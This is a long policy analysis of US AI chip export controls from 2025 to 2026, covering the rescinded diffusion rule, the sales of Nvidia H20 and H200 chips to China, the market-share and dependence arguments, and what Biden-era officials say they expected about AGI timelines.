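BIS announced the rescission two days before companies had to comply. It said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the requirements would have "stifled American innovation" and undermined relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Kessler called the Biden policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and promised to share American AI with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries. MeriTalk had already quoted a BIS spokesperson calling the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic"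 and promising a much simpler one.

These reasons closely follow what companies and governments had been saying since January. BIS did not dispute the capability-risk argument in the rule's preamble, nor did it say whether a model trained with 10^26 operations was dangerous or how fast AI was advancing. Press releases rarely contain a full analysis, but this one was the only formal explanation BIS published for the next 18 months.

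In Riyadh on the same day, David Sacks, then the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, complained that the rule had restricted the spread of American technology, and said that diversion was not a concern with a friend like Saudi Arabia. In June he played down smuggling more generally, pointing out that the newest AI servers come in two-ton racks that an inspector can simply count. That is true of those racks, but an eight-chip H100 server is much lighter, at about the weight of two adults.

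The timing suggests that the administration also wanted to allow an AI deal with the United Arab Emirates, though no official gave this as the reason. President Trump was touring the Gulf that week, and on 15 May the United States and the UAE announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The diffusion rule would have made the deal very hard to carry out. It would have allowed an approved national firm 320,000 H100s by 2027. If each needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, they would use about 450 megawatts, less than a tenth of the campus's planned power. But the rule's compliance deadline explains the date of the rescission announcement just as well.

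BIS issued three pieces of guidance that day. The first warned companies about using advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend line. BIS initially said that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world broke American export law, then softened this to a warning about risk. The second gave advice on spotting diversion. The third covered American chips used to train or run Chinese AI models. It relied on existing "catch-all" controls, which apply when an exporter knows of a prohibited use (summarised by Reed Smith). FDD (2026) later judged the diversion guidance less effective because it was not binding.

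### What replaced the rule

Nothing replaced the diffusion rule for a year and a half. Commerce told GAO in January 2026 that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations and that the department had only begun to replace it. GAO knew of no steps taken by May, according to the decision printed in the Congressional Record.

The Commerce Department sent a draft rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to other agencies for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March without explanation, according to *Washington Pulls the Plug on Its Own AI Chip Export Blueprint* (2026). 3DTested reported that the draft would have made foreign companies invest in return for chips. It also relayed a US official's comment to Reuters that the draft was only an early version.

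Meanwhile, the government made arrangements with individual buyers. Lutnick told senators in June 2025 that allies could have AI chips if approved American companies ran the data centres and their cloud services. Commerce did not apply that condition in November 2025, when it approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips to each of two companies, G42 of the UAE and Humain of Saudi Arabia. According to The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026), BIS gave G42 licence-free access to advanced American AI technology in July 2026, despite allegations that the company had passed technology to China.

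Some members of Congress thought this left too much undecided. Representative Mark Alford, a Republican, believed the Biden rule would have helped China win, but he asked Lutnick to replace it quickly so that companies would have a stable environment (Alford (2025), in *Alford Letter to Secretary Lutnick re AI*). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, and the Republican Mike Rounds agreed with critics about the rule's complexity. They wanted a replacement that would keep the "center of gravity" of AI infrastructure in the United States and require strong security abroad, according to the Senate Banking Committee (2025).

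BIS formally rescinded the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026 and replaced it with a new rule. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) described the new rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive. Morrison Foerster explains which parts of the old system survived.

| Part of the diffusion rule | Position since 19 November 2026 |
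|---|---|
| Licence requirement for chips going to any country | Removed. BIS restored the narrower list of countries from 2023 and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil |
| Control on closed model weights (4E091) | Removed |
| Exception for companies that make or store the chips | Kept |
| Worldwide reach over chips made abroad with American technology | Kept |

BIS chose the five added countries because of their risk of diversion. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments, so Microsoft can build in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian rival can. The exemption resembles Lutnick's condition for allies, and the advantage it gives American cloud companies fits the administration's wish to win foreign markets.

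The Bureau of Industry and Security now threatens penalties instead of setting caps in advance. It said that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that possible penalties included import restrictions and new licence requirements. Data centres that already rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. Eighteen months had passed since the announcement, the shortest time in Anthropic's range for the arrival of powerful AI.

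### Market share as the measure of leadership

Glueck had stated the alternative theory in February 2025, when he urged the United States to "flood the global market" and cut off "the air supply" of its Chinese competitors. Engineers who learn Nvidia's programming tools write software that runs best on Nvidia's chips, so their employers buy more of them, and those sales fund research into the next chip. A Chinese supplier with few foreign customers has less money for research and fewer outside programmers to improve its tools.

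Breaking Defense (2025) suggested drones as a precedent. The United States restricted exports of its unmanned aircraft, and Chinese drones arguably filled the world market as a result. Sacks applied the same reasoning to AI in mid-2025. He thought America would win the race if most of the world used its technology, and lose if the world ran on Huawei chips and DeepSeek models.

Sacks saw an H100 exported to Kuala Lumpur as a sale and a new customer, but the diffusion rule's drafters also counted it towards a cap on frontier computing power outside the favoured countries.

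The White House made the theory official policy on 23 July 2025 in *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. The plan argued that the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" would set world standards and gain economic and military benefits. It proposed selling the full range of American AI to any country willing to join an American alliance, on the grounds that refusing would push customers towards rivals. But it also called for denying computing power to adversaries and for stricter enforcement of the chip controls, including ways to verify where chips are.

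President Trump signed an executive order on exports the same day. It directed Commerce to set up the American AI Exports Program, which a notice in the Federal Register describes. Groups of companies propose complete packages for particular countries or regions. A package has to include:

- chips, servers, storage, cloud services and networking
- systems for preparing and labelling data
- AI models
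- security measures
- applications for a specific use, such as health care or farming

The government can support the packages it selects with loans, loan guarantees, equity investment or insurance against political risk. In October 2025 Commerce asked companies how to run the programme, including which countries to prioritise and whether foreign firms could take part. It received 238 comments. Sellers still have to obey the export controls.

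Requiring a complete package addresses a weakness in the theory. Market share in chips and market share in models can move in opposite directions, because anyone can download an open Chinese model and run it on American hardware. When a Brazilian company runs DeepSeek on Nvidia chips, it helps the American chip industry but hurts American model developers. BIS was already uneasy about this in May 2025, when it warned companies about the use of American chips to run Chinese models.

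### What officials said about AGI

On 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, Sacks rejected forecasts of a "rapid take-off" in a post on X. In these forecasts, the leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave its competitors far behind and soon become a superintelligence. He thought the opposite was happening, with the best models scoring about the same on benchmarks, companies repeatedly overtaking one another, and models developing different strengths. He acknowledged that this could change.

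Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, went further that month, calling the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that events had effectively disproved.

Krishnan's verdict looks premature in December 2026, after a year in which AI improved very quickly. Sacks's has held up better, because his main point was that no single developer would get far ahead of the others, and several leading developers still have similar capabilities. But both men wrote their posts in August, three months after the rescission. The views they expressed are consistent with that decision, but the posts don't show that those views caused it.

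The administration was aware of forecasts that AGI would arrive soon. In an interview published that May, Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. The Action Plan also predicts an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once", which would count as transformative AI under almost any definition. The plan sets no date for these changes and treats them as an enormous opportunity for whoever sells the technology.

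### Does the market-share theory need slow progress?

Foreign customers would have needed time to switch to Chinese suppliers, and in 2025 China had few chips to offer them. Kessler expected Huawei to make 200,000 AI chips that year. The diffusion rule's ordinary cap was 50,000 H100s per country, so even if Huawei's chips had been as good as H100s and all of them had been available for export, they would have matched the caps of only four countries. The Action Plan's concern about losing the global market to Chinese suppliers therefore applies to the late 2020s and beyond. Someone who accepted Anthropic's date of 2027 could reasonably have kept the rule for two years and dealt with the risk of losing customers afterwards.

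Anthropic reported an assessment by DeepSeek that a viable Chinese alternative to American chips and their programming tools was years away. If so, customers would have had little choice but to wait for American hardware. The counterargument is that a shortage of American chips would have given them a reason to help make the Chinese alternative work.

The administration's best reply is that fast progress makes exports more valuable, provided that no developer pulls far ahead of the rest. If AI could do most office work by 2028 and four companies sold roughly equal systems, every country would want enormous amounts of computing power to run them. The United States would gain more from supplying that demand than from a few months' lead in training, and it could threaten to cut off a customer that misbehaved. Sacks's argument is therefore compatible with very rapid improvement, but it requires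 that AI spread among several competing suppliers and that no laboratory turn a small lead into a decisive one by having AI improve itself. Anthropic's letter rests on the opposite assumption, that whoever develops powerful AI first gains an advantage others cannot easily overcome.

Exports could also increase the total computing power that American companies control, depending on whether chips or electricity are scarce. If American companies have more chips than they can power, an H100 in Abu Dhabi might otherwise have sat in a warehouse. But if they have power and too few chips, that H100 would otherwise have gone to a data center in a place like Texas. Anthropic told BIS that both chips and grid equipment were in short supply, and concluded that companies could not build everything at home and abroad in the near term. On that view, selling chips to the Gulf reduces American developers'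 training capacity when short timelines make it most valuable. Sacks could answer that an American company can train models in Abu Dhabi too, although a foreign government would then control the land, the power supply and the guards.

The administration has only partly followed the market-share theory. In its November 2026 rule, BIS set out to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models in foreign data centres, even though those companies pay for American chips. It exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers, because they do not pose the same threat to national security. If the administration had cared only about market share, it would have had no reason to treat the two kinds of customer differently.

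## How has the administration justified selling AI chips to China?

The administration's main argument for the sales is that Chinese developers who build on Nvidia chips will stay dependent on American technology, while Huawei loses orders it needs to catch up. Officials have also cited American jobs, the government's share of the revenue and a bargain over rare earths. They have not tied any of these reasons to a date for transformative AI, although the main argument is much stronger if that date is far away.

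### The H20 in 2025

The administration first tightened the controls, telling Nvidia in April 2025 that it needed a licence to send the H20 to China. Nvidia had designed the chip to fit under the Biden limits, and analysts estimated that it shipped $12 billion worth to China in 2024 (Lim, 2025, *Nvidia takes a $5.5 billion hit from a new Trump ban*). According to Nvidia's securities filing, the government's reason was the risk that H20s would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, which had also worried BIS in October 2022.

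In mid-July Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licences after all. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said on CNBC that China would get only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, and that the United States wanted to sell enough for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, said the sales would deny Huawei a captive home market that it could use to grow and compete abroad.

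Officials also described the reversal as part of a trade deal. Lutnick linked it to China's exports of rare-earth magnets, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 controls a "negotiating chip". This is hard to reconcile with the first explanation, because if selling H20s helps the United States, letting China buy them is hardly a concession. Sullivan, by then out of office, told The Wire China that strong chip controls "should not be up for negotiation".

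In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. President Trump told reporters on 11 August that he had asked for 20% and that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had bargained him down. At the 2024 sales volume, 15% would come to about $1.8 billion a year. The payment does not reduce the risk the government cited in April, because it doesn't make the chips any less useful in a supercomputer. Trump also said that day that the H20 was obsolete, which is relevant to that risk.

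### Were the chips outdated?

Whether a chip is outdated depends on what the buyer wants it for. Training a large model depends mostly on processing power, which TPP measures. Running a finished model depends much more on memory bandwidth, because the chip has to keep reading the model's weights from memory as it produces text.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB a second) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
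| Huawei Ascend 910B | About 5,100 | 1,600 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR (announced figures) | 8,000 | 1,600 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | About 12,500 | 3,200 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 |
| *Limit for case-by-case review since January 2026* | *Below 21,000* | *Below 6,500* |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | 8,000 |

Trump was right that the H20 was obsolete for training, but it was far from obsolete for running models. It has less than a fifth of the 910C's processing power, and Nvidia had kept its TPP just under 2,400, where the 2023 rule starts to apply. But its memory is faster. A model with 70 billion weights, at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. An H20 can read all of them 57 times a second, compared with 46 times for a 910C. The October 2023 thresholds ignored memory bandwidth, so Nvidia could pair a slow processor with very fast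 memory.

The H200 was a generation old in America but better than anything Huawei was selling. It beats Huawei's 910C by about a quarter on processing power and by half on bandwidth. Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20. The institute also estimated that Blackwell chips are only about 1.5 times as fast as the H200 for training, but five times as fast for running models.

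### The H200 decision

Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China, with 25% going to the government. His post gave mostly economic reasons. According to Mediaite's *Trump Announces That China Will Pay the U.S. ‘$25%’*, he wrote that the policy would support jobs, strengthen manufacturing and benefit taxpayers. He also promised to keep America's lead in AI, and pointed out that American customers were already using Blackwell chips, which he was not offering to China. California Insider's *Trump Tells Xi US Will Ship Nvidia H200 Chips to ‘Approved Customers’* quotes his complaint that earlier policy had made companies spend billions on "'degraded' products that nobody wanted".

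The dependence argument was behind the decision, although it was not in the parts of the post that these outlets quoted. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that officials saw the H200 as a compromise between selling Blackwells and selling nothing, which they thought would help Huawei. The decision in effect restored the "sliding scale" that Sullivan had rejected in 2022.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carried out the decision on 13 January 2026. In the press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Under Secretary Kessler said that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" and that controls should evolve with technology. In the rule, BIS cited the need to maintain technological superiority and "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI. BIS had once used much the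 same language to justify refusing sales of these chips. The rule did not mention Huawei or dependence, and it neither repeated nor withdrew the warnings in earlier preambles about what advanced models could do.

The conditions give a better idea of what BIS was worried about. An exporter has to certify that:

- its sales to China will not delay any American order or use up factory capacity that American buyers need
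- the processing power it ships to China in a given model of chip is no more than half of what it has shipped to American customers in that model
- no military or weapons-related user will get the chips or remote access to them
- an independent American laboratory has tested each shipment

The half-share limit is generous. If American customers had bought two million H200s, Nvidia could apply to send one million to China. BIS said the conditions were meant to ensure that China's computing capabilities "do not exceed" those of the United States. This would keep the United States ahead, but it doesn't specify by how much. That would be enough for someone who thinks a lead of a few months is as good as a lead of several years, but Chhabra and Sullivan, who wanted the largest possible lead, would find it far too weak.

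The ceilings are just above the MI325X's figures, so BIS seems to have chosen them to fit products that AMD and Nvidia wanted to sell. In 2022, it based its thresholds on the A100 to stop sales.

### Can the government legally take a cut?

The 15% arrangement was legally doubtful. ECRA forbids the government to charge a fee in connection with the submission, processing or consideration of a licence application. Officials could reply that the companies had agreed to pay a share of later sales, not a fee for considering their applications, but a court might well see the payment as the price of the licence. The Constitution also bans taxes on goods "exported from any State", though this may not cover Nvidia's chips, which are made in Taiwan and could go to China without entering an American state. Nvidia told investors later in August that the government had not published any regulation setting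 out the payment.

A White House official told Reuters that the government would collect its 25% cut as an import tax when the chips arrived from Taiwan for a security review. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the tax uses the same performance thresholds as the export rule. The president has broad power to tax imports on national security grounds, so the government can collect the money without charging a licence fee.

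However, it brings back the constitutional problem. Once an H200 has landed in the United States, sending it on to China is an export from a state. The White House exempted chips for American data centres from the tariff, and a challenger could argue that the remaining tariff is an export tax collected on import. The government would answer that it charges every covered chip on entry, before anyone exports it. The government's position is probably stronger, though the Supreme Court has read the export clause strictly, striking down a harbour charge on exporters in 1998.

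The rule also fits the tariff suspiciously well, because case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States. An H200 that Nvidia shipped directly from Taiwan to Shanghai would face a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave testing as the reason for bringing the chips to the United States and did not mention the tariff revenue.

There may never be a ruling, because the natural plaintiffs, Nvidia and AMD, depend on the goodwill of the department that grants their licences.

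### Does selling chips keep China dependent?

The dependence argument for selling chips to China follows the same reasoning as the administration's wider push for market share. Chinese developers who build on Nvidia's programming tools find it hard to switch, and Huawei loses revenue and users. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that Huang made a broader version of the case in April 2026, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". Nvidia stood to earn billions from the sales, but anyone able to make this argument from experience would also have a financial interest in it.

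There is some evidence that export controls encourage China to develop its own chips. Right after the April 2025 restriction, Marc Einstein of Counterpoint Research warned in Lim's article that such controls would "hasten China's desire for more sophisticated domestic semiconductors".

Critics reply that China's developers are short of computing power, and that selling them more removes their main handicap. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Liza Tobin, who worked on China at the National Security Council under both Trump and Biden, accepted that Beijing wanted to become self-reliant but thought it wasn't yet self-reliant in advanced AI chips. She told The Wire China that the H20 sales had given it "a bridge" from its short-term constraints to that long-term goal. On this view, Chinese developers will use American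 chips only until Huawei can replace them.

Much of the dispute depends on whether Huawei can make enough chips to meet Chinese demand. If it could fill every Chinese order, each H200 sold there would replace one of its Ascend chips, and Huawei would lose revenue, as Sacks said. But if Huawei already sells every chip it can make, each H200 adds to China's total without reducing Huawei's sales. The second case was closer to the truth in 2025, because Huawei could not make nearly as many AI chips as Chinese companies wanted.

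The licences that BIS went on to grant were large by comparison. It approved exports of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). If all of them were H200s, their combined processing power would be:

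879,000 × 15,832 ≈ 13.9 billion TPP

The 200,000 chips Kessler expected Huawei to make in 2025 would come to about 2.5 billion if all were 910Cs. So in six months BIS approved over five times the computing power it had expected Huawei to produce in a year. Huawei has expanded since, but the amount BIS approved is still large by comparison.

The list of buyers is also hard to reconcile with the older military argument. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Being on that list does not by itself make a company a "military end user" under BIS's rules, so the approvals may have been legal. But in 2022, BIS argued that military-civil fusion made it impossible to trust such distinctions.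 Tencent's 150,000 chips are also three times the combined total that the diffusion rule would have let ordinary applicants in a country like Poland buy over three years.

Most critics in Washington repeated the military argument. Representative John Moolenaar also disputed the commercial case for the sales, telling Reuters that China would copy Nvidia's technology, mass-produce it and "seek to end Nvidia as a competitor".

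### Beijing turns the chips down

China's government has been reluctant to let companies buy the chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, and in the following weeks officials pressed companies to avoid the chip. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remark about addiction had helped provoke the officials. By January 2026 Sacks himself was saying that China was rejecting the H200 and had outfoxed the American strategy, as Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, published the day the new rule came out.

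Six months later, on 14 July, Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August Beijing approved a limited number of imports for ByteDance and Tencent, case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that most of each company's American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. The companies had few places to put them, because BIS still presumes that it will refuse chips for Chinese companies' data centres abroad. Hong Kong may be the main exception, since American export rules treat it as part of China.

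This is a problem for the dependence argument, because Chinese developers can't become addicted to chips that their government keeps out. Keeping them out also gives Huawei the protected home market that Sacks wanted to deny it. Still, Beijing seems to have taken Lutnick's theory seriously, since it would have had little reason to turn Nvidia's chips away if it saw no danger in relying on them.

Beijing's reluctance to buy the chips is also awkward for critics of the sales, who must explain why it would refuse computing power if that is the bottleneck. One possible explanation is that Chinese companies and the state want different things. Applications to ship 3.4 million chips suggest that the companies were eager to buy, while officials were prepared to slow them down to help the domestic industry. That trade-off makes much more sense if the government expects a long contest than if it expects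 transformative AI in two years. Beijing may also have been bargaining for Blackwell chips. Its reluctance is decent evidence of its priorities, but it doesn't show that Chinese laboratories have enough chips.

### From approvals to a halt

The policy broke down in the autumn of 2026, with very little official explanation. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals. Caputo and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 11 November that, according to their sources, Trump had approved curbs on Nvidia's sales to China three times and Lutnick had stalled them. If so, the Commerce Department was defending the sales for some time after Trump had started to doubt them. However, the sources are anonymous, and officials have not published Trump's reasons.

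Huang resigned on 12 November. Five days later his interim successor, Colette Kress, told investors that Nvidia had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On 19 November the House committee released the licence figures. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", so they don't show how many chips China received.

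A new rule on remote access from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect the same day. BIS justified it as a way to stop Chinese companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. It cited "rapid advancement" in cloud computing, referring to how easily customers can now rent chips rather than to how capable AI was becoming. Morrison Foerster's list of changes does not include the January policy on H200s, which apparently still stands. The new rule's limit of 12 million TPP for a foreign data centre equals about 760 H200s, yet BIS had approved nearly two hundred times that many chips for Tencent alone.

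### What is a one-year gain worth?

As with the diffusion rule, the two sides are partly arguing about different time periods. Selling chips helps Chinese developers as soon as they install them, while refusing to sell helps Huawei only gradually.

Suppose that American developers are three years ahead of Chinese ones in computing power, and that a large sale of chips gives China a one-year gain. The lead drops to two years and, to keep things simple, stays there. If the United States refuses, it keeps its three-year lead for now, but Huawei grows faster and wears away 0.2 years of the lead every year. These numbers are invented. With *T* as the number of years until transformative AI, the lead when it arrives is:

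- with the sale: 3 − 1 = 2 years
- without the sale: 3 − 0.2*T* years

| Transformative AI arrives in | Lead with the sale | Lead without the sale | Better choice for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 years | 2.6 years | Refuse |
| 5 years | 2 years | 2 years | No difference |
| 15 years | 2 years | 0 years | Sell |

Two people who agree about everything Nvidia and Huawei will do can still disagree about selling AI chips to China if one expects transformative AI in 2028 and the other in 2041.

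The result also depends heavily on the 0.2. If Huawei will grow just as fast either way, because the Chinese state will pay for it, that number should be near zero, and refusing the sales is better at any horizon. Beijing's behaviour lowers the number, since Huawei keeps most of its home market whether or not Washington approves the sales. It also shrinks the one-year gain, because Chinese labs can't train models on chips that never arrive. A three-year lead may also be too generous. Gregory Allen of CSIS wrote in early 2025, in a remark quoted by Lim, that even with very aggressive controls it was unrealistic to expect a lead of "more than a year or two". If he is right, a one-year gain would erase at least half of the lead.

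The table also assumes that each year of a lead is worth the same, no matter when transformative AI arrives or who else has it. Sacks, who expected several companies to keep similar capabilities, would dispute this.

No official appears to have made this reasoning explicit in public. Lutnick, Sacks and Kessler talked about developers, market share and the American technology ecosystem, all of which take years to build up, but they did not say how many years they thought the country had. Sacks came closest when he rejected forecasts of a rapid take-off on 9 August 2025, two days before Trump defended the 15% deal. Someone who holds that view has much less to fear from selling H20s, but Sacks was writing about competition between AI companies, so the link to chip sales is an inference. Chhabra connected the pace of AI with the harm from relaxing the controls when he testified in December 2025,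 but by then he was working for Anthropic.

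## What do Biden officials now say they expected?

Former Biden officials now talk about AI more freely than they did while writing the rules. Several say they were convinced by 2021 or 2022 that computing power would decide who led in AI, and Jake Sullivan says he took seriously the possibility that transformative AI was only a couple of years away. But none appears to have said that, when the government drew up the October 2022 controls, they expected AGI by a particular date.

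### Ben Buchanan

Buchanan, formerly the White House special adviser for AI, told Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* in March 2025 that the Biden team had been "building a foundation for something that was coming". He said it "was not going to arrive during our time in office", so the next administration would have to deal with it. Klein complained that people who expected such a technology within two or three years had few policies to offer. Buchanan replied that someone could extrapolate the trend and conclude that the technology was "coming pretty soon" without yet knowing exactly what to do in 2027 or 2028. He made an exception for the chip controls, which he called "a robustly good thing that we could do early".

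Buchanan probably could not have made his remark about the foundation in that form in 2022. The administration's end date was not settled until the November 2024 election, and in 2022 President Biden could still have served until January 2029. Buchanan was describing an old belief using something he learned later. He also said only when the technology would not arrive, without saying when he expected it.

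He gave a fuller account in late 2025, when he was teaching at SAIS, a graduate school of international affairs. In ChinaTalk's podcast interview *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he said he had arrived at the White House in 2021 with hypotheses that he "believed were sound but couldn't prove to anyone". He had become convinced between 2018 and 2020 that AI would matter for international affairs and that computing power was "the fulcrum". He was persuaded by research on scaling laws, which describe how AI models improve as developers train them with more computing power. He saw more evidence in May 2020, when OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model much larger than its predecessors.

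That summer Buchanan published an article in *Foreign Affairs* called "The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong". He says it argued that the country should focus on computing power instead of data. The article is the best evidence for his account, because he wrote it before he entered government and more than two years before the first chip controls. He can't have borrowed the idea from ChatGPT's success. But the article, as he describes it, was about which ingredient of AI mattered most, not how soon AGI would arrive.

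Buchanan said Tarun Chhabra, Chris McGuire, Saif Khan and Teddy Collins also shared this conviction in 2021. He said Sullivan gave them "a lot of rope" while most of the government was thinking about COVID, Afghanistan and Ukraine. Buchanan wanted to be as aggressive as possible. Looking back, he would have restricted high-bandwidth memory sooner and used performance density as a measure in 2022 instead of 2023.

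The interviewer, Jordan Schneider, asked whether the CHIPS Act, which subsidised American chip factories, had been about AGI. Buchanan said it was "not an AGI-focused policy at all". He was a little more careful about the export controls, saying "those policies don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies". He said that officials had justified the controls by citing nuclear weapons, codebreaking and other uses of the chips, and that everything in that justification was true.

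The second answer is about whether the controls were wise, and it leaves open what their designers had in mind. They could have adopted the controls because they expected very powerful AI, and the controls could still be worthwhile if it never arrives. Buchanan's different answers about the two policies suggest that some of the designers were thinking about very powerful AI, but he may just have been speaking loosely in a long conversation.

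### Why a believer in compute need not expect AGI soon

The scaling laws themselves show how far apart the two beliefs are. In January 2020 researchers at OpenAI, including Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, published a formula for how well a language model predicts the next piece of text. If *L* is the model's error and *C* is the computing power used to train it efficiently, then roughly:

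L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computing power multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so the error falls by 11 percent. A hundred times as much cuts it by about 21 percent. The formula was striking because it held across a huge range of model sizes.

Someone who trusted this formula in 2020 had a strong reason to think that the country with the most chips would build the best models. To predict when AGI would arrive, they also needed to know how fast developers would add computing power and how low the error must fall before a model could do a job such as a chemist's. They could have estimated the first from developers' budgets, but nobody knew the second. They could therefore be certain that chips were important and still have no idea whether AGI was five or fifty years away.

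Someone who thinks computing power is important already has enough reason to support limits on China's access to chips. Also thinking that AGI is near would mainly give them a reason to hurry and to accept more serious drawbacks, such as a quarrel with allies.

### Jake Sullivan

Sullivan, now a professor at Harvard, has given the most direct answer about timelines. In August 2025 Nathan Labenz, host of the AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution, asked him how "AGI pilled" he was, meaning how convinced he was that AGI is coming. Sullivan replied that the arrival of transformative AI "in the next couple of years" was a possibility to take very seriously, according to the transcript, *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*. "I took it very seriously when I was national security adviser," he added. But he did not consider it inevitable, or certain "by '27,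 '28, or even 2030", because very smart people disagreed about it. He treated it as "distinctly possible" in planning.

This is close to what he said in his October 2024 speech, when he told officials to prepare for a range of outcomes. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that, two days before he left office, he warned that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe. So there is good evidence that he held this view by the end of his term, but much less that he held it in 2022. He told Labenz that demonstrations of language models early in his time in office "made an impression" on him, but he did not say what they led him to expect.

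He also said he had read *AI 2027*, shared it widely and called technologists to ask how accurate it was. The scenario came out in April 2025, three months after he left the White House, so his interest in it doesn't show what he thought when he approved the controls.

Labenz then said he thought the controls would hold China back if AGI arrived on the schedule in *AI 2027*, but he was less sure they would if there was still no AGI in 2030. Sullivan answered without discussing dates. He said advanced chips help to make particular weapons and may also help to make "super powerful AI" that gives a country a huge military and intelligence advantage. "Either way", he saw no reason to hand them to a serious competitor. This reasoning, which he recalled as "the original impetus" for the controls, does not depend on when or whether AGI arrives.

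In the same answer, he said language models later "made us think differently about what exactly is inside the yard". The "yard" comes from his phrase "small yard, high fence", which means tight restrictions on a small number of technologies. By his account, the security argument came first, and progress in AI then changed which products the government thought it should restrict.

Seven months later, he described AI as an earlier concern. He told The Wire China in March 2026 that "even in 2022 before the release of ChatGPT" his team had been convinced that AI would "transform basically everything" and that computing power was central to it. He offered this to explain the best-known line of his 2022 speech, about keeping "as large of a lead as possible". The two accounts are compatible, because a team can be sure that AI matters and still change its mind about which chips to restrict. But his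 claim about AI's importance grew stronger as AI improved. In the speech, he had treated AI as one part of computing and given biotechnology and clean energy similar importance.

"Transform basically everything" also has no date attached. Electricity transformed basically everything over about half a century.

In ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan*, a 2025 interview, Sullivan said that a world "rapidly approaching AGI" called for different choices from one in which AI improves unevenly and within limits. He complained that people were designing strategy without working out how confident they were in either scenario. He was talking mainly about the current government and AI companies, but his own October 2024 speech, which gave no probabilities, is open to the same criticism.

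According to PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China*, broadcast in February 2026, Sullivan has since set out eight scenarios for competition with China in a *Foreign Affairs* article with Tal Feldman. Feldman worked on AI in the Biden administration. Most of the scenarios would have been of little use to an official who was sure AGI would arrive by 2027.

### The 2022 exercise in the Situation Room

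The strongest sign that the White House was thinking about AGI in 2022 is a classified planning exercise. Billy Perrigo, who spoke to Sullivan, reported in Time's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* (August 2025) that Sullivan had begun an interagency process in 2022 to prepare for the possibility of AGI's arrival. Officials met in the White House Situation Room and tried to anticipate what the United States and China would each do in an AI race. Sullivan said this included "playing them against each other to see how the race might unfold". The Departments of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce took part, along with the White House science office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

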